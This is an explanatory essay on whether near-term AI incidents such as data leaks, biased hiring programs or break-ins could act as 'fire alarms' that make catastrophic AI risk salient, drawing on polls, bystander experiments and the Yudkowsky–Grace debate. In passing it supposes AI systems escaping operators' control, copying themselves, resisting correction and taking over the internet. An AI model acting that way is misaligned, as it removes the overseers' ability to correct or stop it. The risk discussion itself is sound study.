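# Fire alarms for AI risk: do near-term incidents make catastrophic risk salient?

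## What a fire alarm for AI risk would be

Some people who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe hope that smaller, visible harms will come first and lead the public and governments to take the larger danger seriously. Such a harm might be a leak of private data, a hiring program that discriminates against one group of applicants, or an AI system that breaks into a company's computers. Writers on AI risk call such an event a "warning shot" or a "fire alarm", and do not always distinguish between the two terms.

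Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the chief executive of an AI company had privately described a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the 1986 Soviet nuclear accident, as the best case because it would get governments to regulate. Russell did not name the executive, and his account is second-hand evidence of one person's view. But the expectation that a disaster would prompt regulation is widespread. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), lists a "Chernobyl moment" among the common predictions about that race, but argues that it would probably change little.

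### Catastrophic risk and near-term harm

Catastrophic risk, also called extreme risk, is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, up to extinction or loss of human control. An example would be an AI system that escapes its operators' control and copies itself faster than anyone can shut it down.

Some papers separate catastrophic from existential risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "catastrophic" for harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and "existential" for harms that wipe out humanity or permanently hold it back. Others combine the two. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes a set of safety tests for language models, does this and lists biowarfare, rogue AI agents and severe economic disruption as examples of extreme risks. The broader grouping is more useful for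 studying public alarm because pollsters ask about the survival of humanity and hardly ever about harm to a tenth of the population.

Near-term harm is damage that AI systems do now, such as when a bank's program turns down creditworthy applicants because of their ethnic group. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) collects earlier definitions, most of which describe near-term issues as those that society already faces or will face very soon. The standard examples are data privacy, algorithmic bias and accidents with self-driving cars.

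Near-term incidents differ from catastrophes mainly in size rather than timing, because a catastrophe could also come soon. Kommersant's report on a *Politico* poll (2026) describes a warning by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that within six to twelve months a swarm of runaway models might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

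Near-term harms look promising as alarms because people can picture them. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* notes that they tend to be concrete, specific and fairly well understood. The MLCommons paper, by contrast, called future risks speculative and hard to measure, though it made that judgement in 2024 about models much weaker than today's. The hope is that a concrete incident would make the larger danger easier to picture too, so that people unmoved by arguments about runaway AI would start to find the idea believable.

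### Warning signs, warning shots and fire alarms

A warning sign is anything that raises concern about a danger, even if it does no harm and isn't an accident. *Warning shot*, a glossary entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists public outreach campaigns and an exceptionally persuasive book among the possible warning signs for AI.

A warning shot is a harmful event, short of the worst, that raises concern about a greater danger of the same kind. Sources disagree about how much harm it takes. The EA Forum entry requires a global catastrophe, a standard that few nuclear accidents, if any, would meet. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an introductory page, traces the term's use in AI safety to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. The page separates a narrow sense, which requires something like mass death, from a broad one, which covers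 any AI-caused event that inspires concern. If an AI system tried to break out of its safeguards and its operators caught it before it did any damage, that would be a warning shot only in the broad sense. The page also calls the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant a notable warning shot, which fits the broad sense much better than the narrow one.

A fire alarm is a public signal that makes a danger common knowledge, so people can react without embarrassment. Common knowledge means that everyone knows of the danger, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which draws on an experiment in which groups of students sat still while smoke filled the room.

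Common knowledge is a stronger condition than widespread knowledge. Suppose every employee in an office has privately read a notice that the building is unsafe. None of them can tell whether the others know, so the first to walk out risks looking foolish. If the manager then reads the notice aloud at a meeting, the employees learn nothing new about the building, but each sees the others hear the news, and anyone can leave without looking foolish.

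Accounts differ on what a fire alarm must make common knowledge. In the EA Forum's entry, it is the fact that a technology poses an existential risk. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher who doubts that such alarms are common or necessary, takes Yudkowsky to mean common knowledge that alarm about AGI is "socially acceptable instead of embarrassing". The second condition is easier to meet. People leave a building during a fire drill even though everyone knows it is not burning, because everyone also knows that leaving is normal. Similarly, a government could treat AI catastrophe as a respectable subject for legislation while most of its members still thought it unlikely.

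A fire alarm also doesn't have to hurt anyone. AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* uses the term for signs that AI has become highly capable, and "warning shot" for events that involve damage or misbehaviour. An AI achievement would work as an alarm only if people had agreed beforehand on what it meant. Various writers proposed success at chess, Go and the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation) as signs that AGI was near. AI systems went on to succeed at all three, but most people didn't take this as the signal because there had never been wide agreement on any of them.

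The table applies the three terms to four invented events.

| Event | Warning sign? | Warning shot? | Fire alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A persuasive book on AI danger | Yes | No | Only if readers know that others accept its message too |
| An AI system tries to escape and its operators stop it before any damage | Yes, if it worries people | In the broad sense only | Only if the news gets out and people see one another take it seriously |
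| An AI system causes a deadly disaster | Yes, if people blame AI | Yes, on the same condition | Only if people also know that others blame AI |
| An AI system passes a test that people had publicly agreed on as the danger mark | Yes | No | Yes |

Writers often use "fire alarm" and "warning shot" as synonyms, according to the EA Forum entry, and later uses of "fire alarm" sometimes drop the social psychology altogether, according to AISafety.info. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, for instance, applies "warning shots" to any major event that raises more alarm about AI. This loose usage can cause purely verbal disagreements. If one person says there have already been several AI warning shots and another says no fire alarm has sounded, both may be right.

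### Salience, and three things that polls measure

Salience is how readily a risk comes to mind and how high it ranks among a person's concerns. It differs from how likely the person thinks the risk is. A homeowner on a flood plain may consider a flood quite likely and still go a year without thinking about it.

Surveys on AI measure at least three things that are easy to confuse: whether people think a catastrophe is likely, whether they worry about it, and whether they rank it among the most important issues. American polls from autumn 2026 give very different figures for the three.

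In mid-September, the firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico how great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of the same month, asked about worry rather than likelihood and found 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

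Polls about priorities give quite different results. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the congressional elections, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked eleventh out of sixteen issues, just behind gun policy. Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" This is a harder test because respondents get no list to choose from. In the autumn, only 1% gave an answer in "advancement of computers/technology", the nearest category to AI in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table.

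Part of the gap between 44% and 1% comes from how the questions were asked. Pew's respondents saw AI on a list and could call as many issues very important as they liked. Gallup's respondents had to think of AI unprompted, so the open question measures salience, as defined above, more directly. However, Gallup's category only roughly captures concern about AI, and someone who fears losing a job to AI might well answer "unemployment".

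Neither question is specifically about catastrophic risk. A voter who tells Pew that AI matters a great deal may be thinking of electricity bills or school essays. In the same survey, 61% said they dislike political leaders who support building data centres near them. So even 44% is probably too high an estimate of the share of voters who prioritise extreme risk.

In these figures, belief in the danger and worry about it are already high, so an incident has less room to raise them than to raise the priority people give the risk. A poll that shows more people worried after an incident does not by itself show that the risk has become more salient.

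### Five steps from incident to action

For an incident to work in the way its advocates hope, a chain of things has to happen.

1. People notice the event. Damage helps here. A blackout across several countries would need no announcement, but if engineers stop an escape attempt inside a laboratory, the public hears of it only if someone chooses to tell.

2. People attribute the event to AI. Attribution is a public judgement, and it can go wrong in both directions: an epidemic might pass for a natural one although its maker had used AI to design the pathogen, and people might blame AI for an ordinary computer failure. They may also accept that AI played a part and still put the blame on whoever was using it. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, commented on the university's poll that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening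 humans. A public with that outlook may see a break-in by a criminal with an AI tool as a story about crime.

3. Concern spreads from that harm to extreme risk. This is spillover: a rise in concern about catastrophic risk that comes from hearing of a near-term harm. It requires people to see the two as related, and some incidents make that much easier than others. Anger about a biased lending program can lead to better rules for lending without anyone giving a thought to loss of control. An AI system that acts against its operators' wishes is closer to the feared catastrophe, and Kommersant made the connection in its article on the Politico poll, where it cited the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a sign that the worry was no longer only theoretical.

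4. People learn that others are concerned too. Without this step there can be a great deal of private worry and very little public movement. It is the step that makes an incident a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, and the one that loose talk of warning shots most often leaves out.

5. The concern gains priority and leads to action. It has to compete with the economy and health care for attention, and somebody has to have a workable measure to propose. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) cautions that warning shots may draw attention to the problem of AI systems that seek power, and that the attention may still not produce a solution if the problem is hard. Carlsmith would rather have them early, when they are easier to control and leave more time to respond. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* locates the obstacle in the incentives of the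 competitors. In its model a disaster slows the race only if it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for instance because governments respond by making developers liable for damage. Under some beliefs about oneself and one's rivals, the disaster speeds the race up.

An incident leads to action only if all five steps hold, so modest doubts about each step add up. If each step had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, an incident would lead to action about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is illustrative, and the true chances surely differ between steps and between incidents.

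The order can also vary. People who see their neighbours worry may reconsider an incident they had dismissed. Officials may act on a private briefing before voters care, and Russell's unnamed executive seems to have had such a direct route from disaster to regulation in mind. Even then, the officials themselves have to notice the event, attribute it to AI and conclude that worse could follow.

The least controlled evidence on these steps comes from disasters in other fields, where many causes act at once. Evidence from the aftermath of AI scandals and from polls repeated over time falls in between. The most controlled evidence comes from experiments that show different messages to randomly chosen groups.

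## The smoke-filled room and why people wait for one another

The idea that people need an alarm before they act comes from research on witnesses to emergencies. After a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, newspapers reported that 38 bystanders had watched for half an hour without helping. The story may well be wrong. Barleben and O'Mahony write in *Bystander Effect* that it is unclear whether any neighbour heard Genovese's cries and failed to alert the authorities. But the story led two social psychologists to test how other people's presence affects someone who sees signs of danger.

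### The smoke experiment

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had students fill in a questionnaire in a room where smoke soon came out of a vent. Some students sat alone, some sat with two actors who posed as participants and ignored the smoke, and the rest sat in groups of three strangers, all real participants.

Among the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with the two actors. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups of strangers, even though the smoke grew thick enough to make people cough.

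The groups of three strangers reported the smoke far less often than three people acting independently would have. A lone person failed to report it 25% of the time. Three independent people would all fail only about 1.6% of the time (0.25³), so at least one would report it about 98% of the time. In the real groups, someone reported it only 38% of the time, about half the rate for one person alone. The small samples can't explain a gap this wide. Even if the true rate for a lone person were 50%, at least one of three independent people would report the smoke 87.5% of the time.

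If the members of a three-person group acted independently, each would need only about a 14% chance of reporting for the group to produce a report 38% of the time. That is close to the 10% for students beside the actors. Strangers given no instructions held one another back almost as much as actors told to look calm.

### Why nobody moved

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately worry but stay calm in public, and each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. In the smoke-filled room, a student who noticed the smoke and wasn't sure what it was would glance at the other two before doing anything that might look silly. The other two would be doing the same, and all three would keep their faces blank. Each would see two people who seemed unbothered, take that as evidence that the smoke was harmless, and go back to the questionnaire, even though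 nobody had learned anything about the smoke itself.

The students' later accounts complicate this. Those who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. None admitted to hiding any fear, and almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

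There are two accounts of how being in a group affected the people in the smoke-filled room. They may have suspected a fire and kept quiet to avoid looking scared, or the calm around them may have convinced them that the smoke was harmless. Latané and Darley leaned towards the second account, as Grace points out, while Yudkowsky's essay relies on the first. The difference matters for any alarm because people who are hiding their fear only need permission to show it, while those who have decided there is no danger need to be persuaded that it is real.

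A second experiment from the same year fits neither account well. Darley and Latané put each participant in a separate room with an intercom, over which they heard someone apparently having an epileptic seizure. Participants could not see one another, so they had no calm faces to misread and no audience to be embarrassed in front of. Yet those who thought they alone could hear the seizure reacted, on average, in less than a third of the time the others took. The standard explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes somebody else will deal with the emergency.

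Psychologists still list all three explanations, as *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* does. A fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense would help with embarrassment and probably with pluralistic ignorance. It would do little about diffusion of responsibility, because everyone in a crowd can know that the others heard the alarm too and still assume that someone else has called the fire brigade.

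### Where bystanders do help

Later research confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present, a finding known as the bystander effect. Barleben and O'Mahony describe a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida in which people helped more often when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with fewer than 53% in groups.

The average effect is much milder than the smoke experiment suggests. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. If willingness to help follows a bell curve, a shift of that size would lower a helping rate of 75% to about 63%. The effect was weaker when the other bystanders were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing. The smoke experiment's famous 10% figure came from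 a set-up with actors, the kind that exaggerates the effect most.

Danger weakened the effect too. The Psychologist reported an experiment in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of people sitting alone went to help, but only 6% of those who had company did. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. People sitting alone were no more likely to help when the man was large, but company almost stopped holding people back. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly as a real one, so they have less doubt about what is going on and less need to look to others for the answer.

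Footage of real emergencies is even more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and just under four of them did something, but at least one stepped in during 90.9% of the conflicts, if only with a calming gesture. Each additional bystander raised the odds that the victim got help by about 10%.

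This is consistent with the bystander effect, which concerns the chance that a particular person will act. Being in a large crowd can make each person less willing to act, even if someone in the crowd still does. The smoke experiment was unusual because the group as a whole did worse than one person alone.

Researchers disagree about how much the level of danger affects whether bystanders help. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites the 2011 meta-analysis as evidence that the bystander effect can reverse in violent emergencies, making people more likely to help when others are present. But *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review that covers the camera studies, cites work by Marie Lindegaard and colleagues in which the level of danger made no difference to whether bystanders intervened. One possible reason is that a street fight is obviously an emergency at any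 level of violence, so extra danger does little to make that clearer.

The smoke-filled room is a poor model of emergencies in general, but a better one of an ambiguous danger among strangers who aren't talking. AI catastrophe is an ambiguous danger, since experts disagree about whether it will happen at all. But people talk about it constantly, and the students might have left the room much sooner if they had asked each other whether they were seeing smoke.

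### How an alarm changes beliefs about other people

Yudkowsky starts by observing that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms turn out to be drills or burnt toast. Yet people who sit still when they see smoke will often leave when an alarm rings. He argues that this is because an alarm, like the notice read aloud at the office meeting, creates common knowledge, whereas smoke leaves each person wondering what the others make of it.

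The weaker evidence can have the stronger effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a person would lose 100 points by being caught in a fire and 10 by looking foolish. The person leaves if the expected loss from staying is larger than the expected loss from leaving.

| Signal | Chance of a real fire | Expected loss from staying | Chance of looking foolish | Expected loss from leaving | Decision |
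|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 5% | 5 | 90% | 9 | Stay |
| Alarm | 1% | 1 | 5% | 0.5 | Leave |

The person in the top row stays put even though a fire is five times as likely there as in the bottom row. People in the bottom row leave because what they expect others to think of them has changed.

A 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter extends the point from one person to a crowd. Each member has a threshold, the number of other people who must act before that member will join in. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 acts without prompting. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with a threshold of 2. The chain continues until all 100 have acted.

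If a single threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still acts, but everyone else needs to see at least two people act, so no one follows. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Yet an onlooker would see a lone eccentric instead of a mass movement, and might conclude that this second crowd didn't care.

An alarm can get the stalled crowd moving without changing anyone's threshold. Suppose people count those they expect to leave as well as those they have seen leave, and the alarm leads everyone to expect at least two others to leave. The two people with thresholds of 2 now get up. With the first person, that makes three, enough for the person with a threshold of 3 to leave, and the rest follow. The expectation comes true because people act on it, even if nobody has become more afraid of the fire.

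The same arithmetic also shows that common knowledge isn't essential. If one of the two people with a threshold of 2 privately becomes a little more worried and their threshold drops to 1, the whole crowd moves again. An alarm changes everyone's expectations at once, but one more person willing to go early can have the same effect.

### Yudkowsky's argument against waiting

In 2017, Yudkowsky argued against the view that it was too early to work on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. He said that people who hold this view are in effect planning to wait for an event that shows everyone AGI is near. He thought no such event would come.

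Part of his case is that experts are bad at telling when a breakthrough is close, even when it is their own. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. People further from the work know even less, because the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows rather than the average researcher.

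These examples prove less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky picked cases where the experts were wrong in one direction. He accepts that people also said "decades away" when it really was decades away. The cases do show that a confident "not soon" sounds the same whether it is right or wrong. A reader of the essay compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. That takes twenty rolls on average, and the forecast is still "about twenty more" just before the 1 comes up.

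Yudkowsky also doubted that most forecasts of distant AGI came from any real model of progress. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cited a survey of 352 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of automating every occupation within 121 years, but a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that respondents were guessing. The order of the questions may also have contributed, because those asked about occupations had first given dates for several particular jobs.

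The essay's central claim is that no sign short of AGI itself will settle the matter. There will be many earlier signs, but people will always be able to explain them away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Early successes tend to come on the tasks whose difficulty people had overestimated most, so people can reply each time that the task never required much intelligence. Yudkowsky added that the signs leading scientists said they were waiting for, such as personally seeing how to build AGI with current tools, would arrive too late to serve as a warning.

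He concludes that anyone waiting for the alarm will wait until it is too late. He suggests that people who feel too uncertain to act test themselves by imagining that they thought there was a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, and that everyone else thought so too and agreed on the proper response. If acting would then feel easy, uncertainty about the date is not why they hesitate.

This conclusion requires less psychology than the essay uses. If no clear sign will come, waiting for one is a bad plan, whether people fail to act because they are embarrassed, unsure or expecting someone else to do it.

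### From the arrival of AGI to incidents

Yudkowsky was writing about when AGI would arrive, mainly for people who might work on making it safe. He wasn't asking whether a data breach or an accident would alarm the public. But a commenter on the essay soon extended the idea to incidents, suggesting that an AI-related accident, such as a computer virus attacking a nuclear power station, could change public attitudes at once. The commenter called this an "AI Chernobyl". Russell attributed the same hope to the unnamed chief executive.

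The extension changes the argument in three ways. An incident is evidence that AI can do harm, but it may be weak evidence of how close AGI is. The people who have to respond are voters and officials instead of researchers choosing what to work on. And they have no agreed response. Everybody knows what to do when a fire alarm rings, but an incident could convince the whole world that AI is dangerous and still leave it divided over what to do. Grace raises a similar problem with Hiroshima. The whole world could see that the bomb dropped on 6 August 1945 was dangerous, yet Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later, and it isn't obvious what "leaving the building" would have meant for everyone else.

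The essay itself gives a reason to doubt this hope. Yudkowsky proposes a "law of continued failure", under which an institution that has made a gross and obvious mistake will probably not correct it after the next disaster. His example is a country that protects all its bank accounts with nine-digit numbers as passwords. Officials capable of responding well to a leak of a hundred million of those numbers would never have set up such a system. This is a rule of thumb with no data behind it, and it seems too strong as a general law, since institutions do sometimes reform after a disaster. But it suggests asking of any incident whether officials had failed to notice the problem or had known about it and left it alone, because news of a disaster is much more useful to officials who hadn't noticed.

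### Grace's reply

Grace replied in 2021 with an essay on being "groupstruck", her word for being hampered in any way by the presence of others. She argued that people rarely escape danger through such alarms, so the lack of one matters less than Yudkowsky thought, though she didn't claim that an alarm for AGI would come. In her account, evidence builds up, conversation gradually becomes more serious, and a few brave people speak early despite the embarrassment, a process that the presence of others slows but doesn't stop.

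She begins with literal fire alarms, which people often ignore. The psychologist Dominic Abrams reran the smoke experiment on film with a smoke alarm sounding. A person alone jumped up to investigate, while people surrounded by actors stayed in their seats. In another filmed test, people who heard a fire alarm sat waiting for instructions, then moved quickly once a person in a safety vest told them to go. When a Woolworths store in Manchester caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. The evidence is thin, since Abrams never wrote up the rerun and it relied on actors, but it is enough to show that an alarm doesn't reliably get a group to move.

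These failures create a logical problem for the common-knowledge account. If people sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one can't be certain that others will take it seriously, and common knowledge requires that certainty. In the table above, the alarm works because the chance of looking foolish falls to 5%. If that chance were above 10%, the person would stay.

Grace suggests several other ways in which a fire alarm could get people out:

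- It wakes people who are asleep or tells people in another room about a fire that they can't see. She thinks this is a large part of what alarms do.
- It gives cautious people something to point to other than their own judgement. "The alarm went off" is easier to defend than "I thought I smelled something."
- It comes with an authority, such as a school or the fire brigade, that will make trouble for anyone who stays.
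- It is so loud that even people who aren't worried want to leave.

None of these depends on everyone knowing what everyone else knows, and most of them can work a little at a time.

Grace is also unsure that embarrassment about fear explains the smoke experiment. Many harmless acts are difficult in front of other people, such as wearing a cape or correcting a professor's equation during a lecture. A person who saw banknotes falling past the window might also hesitate to leave a quiet room. Perhaps walking out looks like an attempt to get the others to follow, which is humiliating if nobody does. The two explanations differ on what should happen if someone says, "I'm just going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." If people are ashamed of fear, saying this should make it harder to leave, because the speaker is admitting fear, but if they are reluctant to lead, it should make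 it easier, because the speaker is releasing the others from following. Grace's intuition is that it would help, but she did not run the experiment.

The groups may also have been right, and the lone individuals too jumpy. Three people who all doubt that smoke is dangerous have more information than one. The experiments can't settle this, since the smoke was never dangerous. Grace still thinks the pressure against showing fear is somewhat stronger overall than the pressure to show it.

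The pressure can also change direction once an issue has a following. Many people voice their fears proudly because their own side applauds and they don't mind the other side's mockery. Bystander research offers some evidence that whether company holds people back depends on who is present. Barleben and O'Mahony describe work by Mark Levine and Simon Crowther in which women who watched footage of a man attacking a woman said they would be more likely to intervene among other women and less likely among men. Similarly, a person surrounded by colleagues who already worry about AI may find it awkward not to worry.

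Concern about other technologies grew without a single decisive moment, according to Grace. In the 1970s a few biologists became uneasy about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The argument escalated despite opposition from other scientists, until scientists discussed it at a conference at Asilomar in California. For the ozone layer, the nearest thing to an alarm was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which was produced because some people were already worried enough to investigate.

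AI has partial alarms of the same kind. By 2021 a worried person could cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, or point out that AI could write code. Stephen Hawking's warnings also let people cite a famous physicist's judgement instead of having to defend their own. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk later served a similar purpose, with many signatories. According to AISafety.info, some people also saw the release of ChatGPT as partly an alarm.

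### How much of the model survives

Yudkowsky's prediction that no sign would settle the argument has held up well. He imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI reassuring people that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and people still disagree about how near AGI is and what it would look like.

His picture of people trapped in silence has held up less well. Heads of AI companies now warn of catastrophe in public, as Amodei did, and few people would call the subject as embarrassing as it was in 2017, though no single event made it acceptable. This gradual change is much closer to Grace's account, in which each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. It also fits the threshold model, in which one more early mover can lead everyone else to act.

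The threshold model also raises a problem for Grace's argument, because a gradual process can stall at a small gap in people's thresholds. A commenter on her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, argued that the rarity of natural alarms is exactly the problem, and cited COVID-19 and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as cases where people failed to coordinate in time. Both show that gradual concern can come too late, but neither is a good example of pluralistic ignorance. Before the Challenger launch, engineers objected openly and managers overruled them. COVID-19 was common knowledge everywhere within months, yet governments still disagreed about what to do. People had spoken up in both cases, so an alarm that only made it safe to speak would not have helped much.

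The finding about the large, violent man may be the most useful one for AI incidents. When people could plainly see the danger, the presence of others hardly kept them from acting, and they needed no alarm. An AI incident can make its own damage just as plain, but whether it points to a much larger danger is still open to argument. People will therefore keep looking to one another for cues on that question, much as the students did.

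To address this difficulty, Grace proposes building alarms in advance. Researchers would choose a measurable sign of danger before it appears, and agree with some respected body on what people should do when it does. Agreeing is easier then because people don't look frightened when they write a rule for a future emergency. Somebody must also carry out the rule. Grace compares that person to a fire warden, and suggests that an AI company could employ one with the authority to halt a project.

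## The argument that present harms can make extreme risks salient

Somebody would have to build Grace's alarms before the danger appeared. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe hope that ordinary AI harms will do the same job without any preparation. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People judge a danger by the examples that come easily to mind.
2. Near and concrete dangers move people more than distant and abstract ones.
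3. Present harms and extreme risks share causes, such as AI systems that nobody can inspect, badly specified goals and weak oversight.
4. Therefore a privacy breach or a biased algorithm can serve as the example that brings extreme risk to mind.

The three premises are fairly strong, but the conclusion is weaker, because someone can accept all of them and still see no connection between a biased algorithm and human extinction.

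### Judging danger by examples

In *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people estimate how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

In one of their studies, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median guess was that first place was twice as common. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "make" or "joke".

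The shortcut usually works because common things tend to be easier to recall. It goes wrong when something other than frequency, such as heavy news coverage, makes an example memorable.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Their main example is Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They expect stories like his to make people think these deaths are more common than they may be, and to push AI up the political agenda. They report that hardly anyone searched the web for "AI regulation" until the press covered chatbot-related suicides in late August 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. This is only weak evidence against spillover, because few worried people would type those exact words.

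People in the letter study could recall words with a K in them, but nobody can recall an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. People can only imagine one. Tversky and Kahneman's account also covers imagined events. For example, someone might judge a politician's chance of losing an election by thinking of ways it could happen. A near-term harm would therefore have to make an AI catastrophe easier to imagine.

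### Why distance matters

Psychological distance is how far away something feels in time, space, social connection or likelihood. People tend to think about distant events more abstractly than close ones. Extreme AI risk feels distant in most of these ways because it lies in the future, many people think it unlikely, and nobody knows anyone who has been through it.

Trippenbach and colleagues list three reasons why warnings of extinction fail to move people. People avoid thinking about their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself seems unrealistic. And they engage best with information they can relate to their own lives.

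One apparent exception is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that nuclear war wasn't abstract in 1983, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This lends some support to the hope that AI incidents could serve as fire alarms, since a smaller disaster had made a larger one imaginable. But the smaller disaster was of the same kind as the larger one, whereas a leak of medical records looks nothing like an AI takeover.

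Experiments show that people can come to feel closer to a risk they have never experienced. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after an imagined event. They tested it in one experiment on cuts to science funding, with 1,007 participants, and another on a cyberattack on satellites, with 894. In the science experiment, one group used the tool to write about having to wait 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut training grants. One comparison group read an expert-written story on the same subject, and another used the tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

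The table gives the effects of the personal story in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels | Irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Irrelevant writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

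The story made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it clearly changed policy views only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect there because satellite security is less polarising. They changed the questions between the two experiments, so the results aren't strictly comparable. In the science experiment, the change in policy views came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject. If the same holds for AI, people who have already heard many warnings will be harder to persuade than people who have heard none.

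These participants also imagined the danger that the policy was meant to address. For near-term incidents to work as fire alarms, concern about one danger must lead to concern about a different one, which is harder to achieve.

### What present harms and extreme risks have in common

A hypothetical hiring program shows how the same flaws could cause both present and extreme harm. A company wants good employees, but it trains the program to copy its managers' past choices. Those managers preferred men, so the program learns to favor them. Nobody can look inside the program to see why it rejects a particular applicant, and the company uses it without checking the results. A far more capable system with a badly specified goal, hidden reasoning and careless owners could do far more damage.

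Some technical researchers take the overlap between near-term and long-term AI risks seriously. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) cites a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on preventing AI systems from doing unintended harm. The 2016 paper describes the problems in terms of existing AI, but Amodei said in an interview that they applied equally to future systems, and that people in both the near-term and long-term camps had praised the paper.

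The overlap is limited, however, because the company can switch its hiring program off. Arguments for extreme risk usually add that a system could act on its own, would have some reason to resist correction and could gain enough power to succeed. A biased algorithm has no bearing on these claims. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) ask whether today's failures are small-scale proofs of later ones. The hiring program is such a proof for badly specified goals, but not for loss of control.

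### Proposals to join the two agendas

Several researchers proposed bringing together people who study present harms and people who study extreme risks. Their reasons differ, and few concern public alarm.

Baum described a dispute between "presentists", who want attention to go to existing AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to radically transformative AI. He thought it was better to distinguish researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest from those who care about its effects on society. To enlarge the second group, he suggested starting with present harms, since researchers can accept that these matter without believing in any speculative technology.

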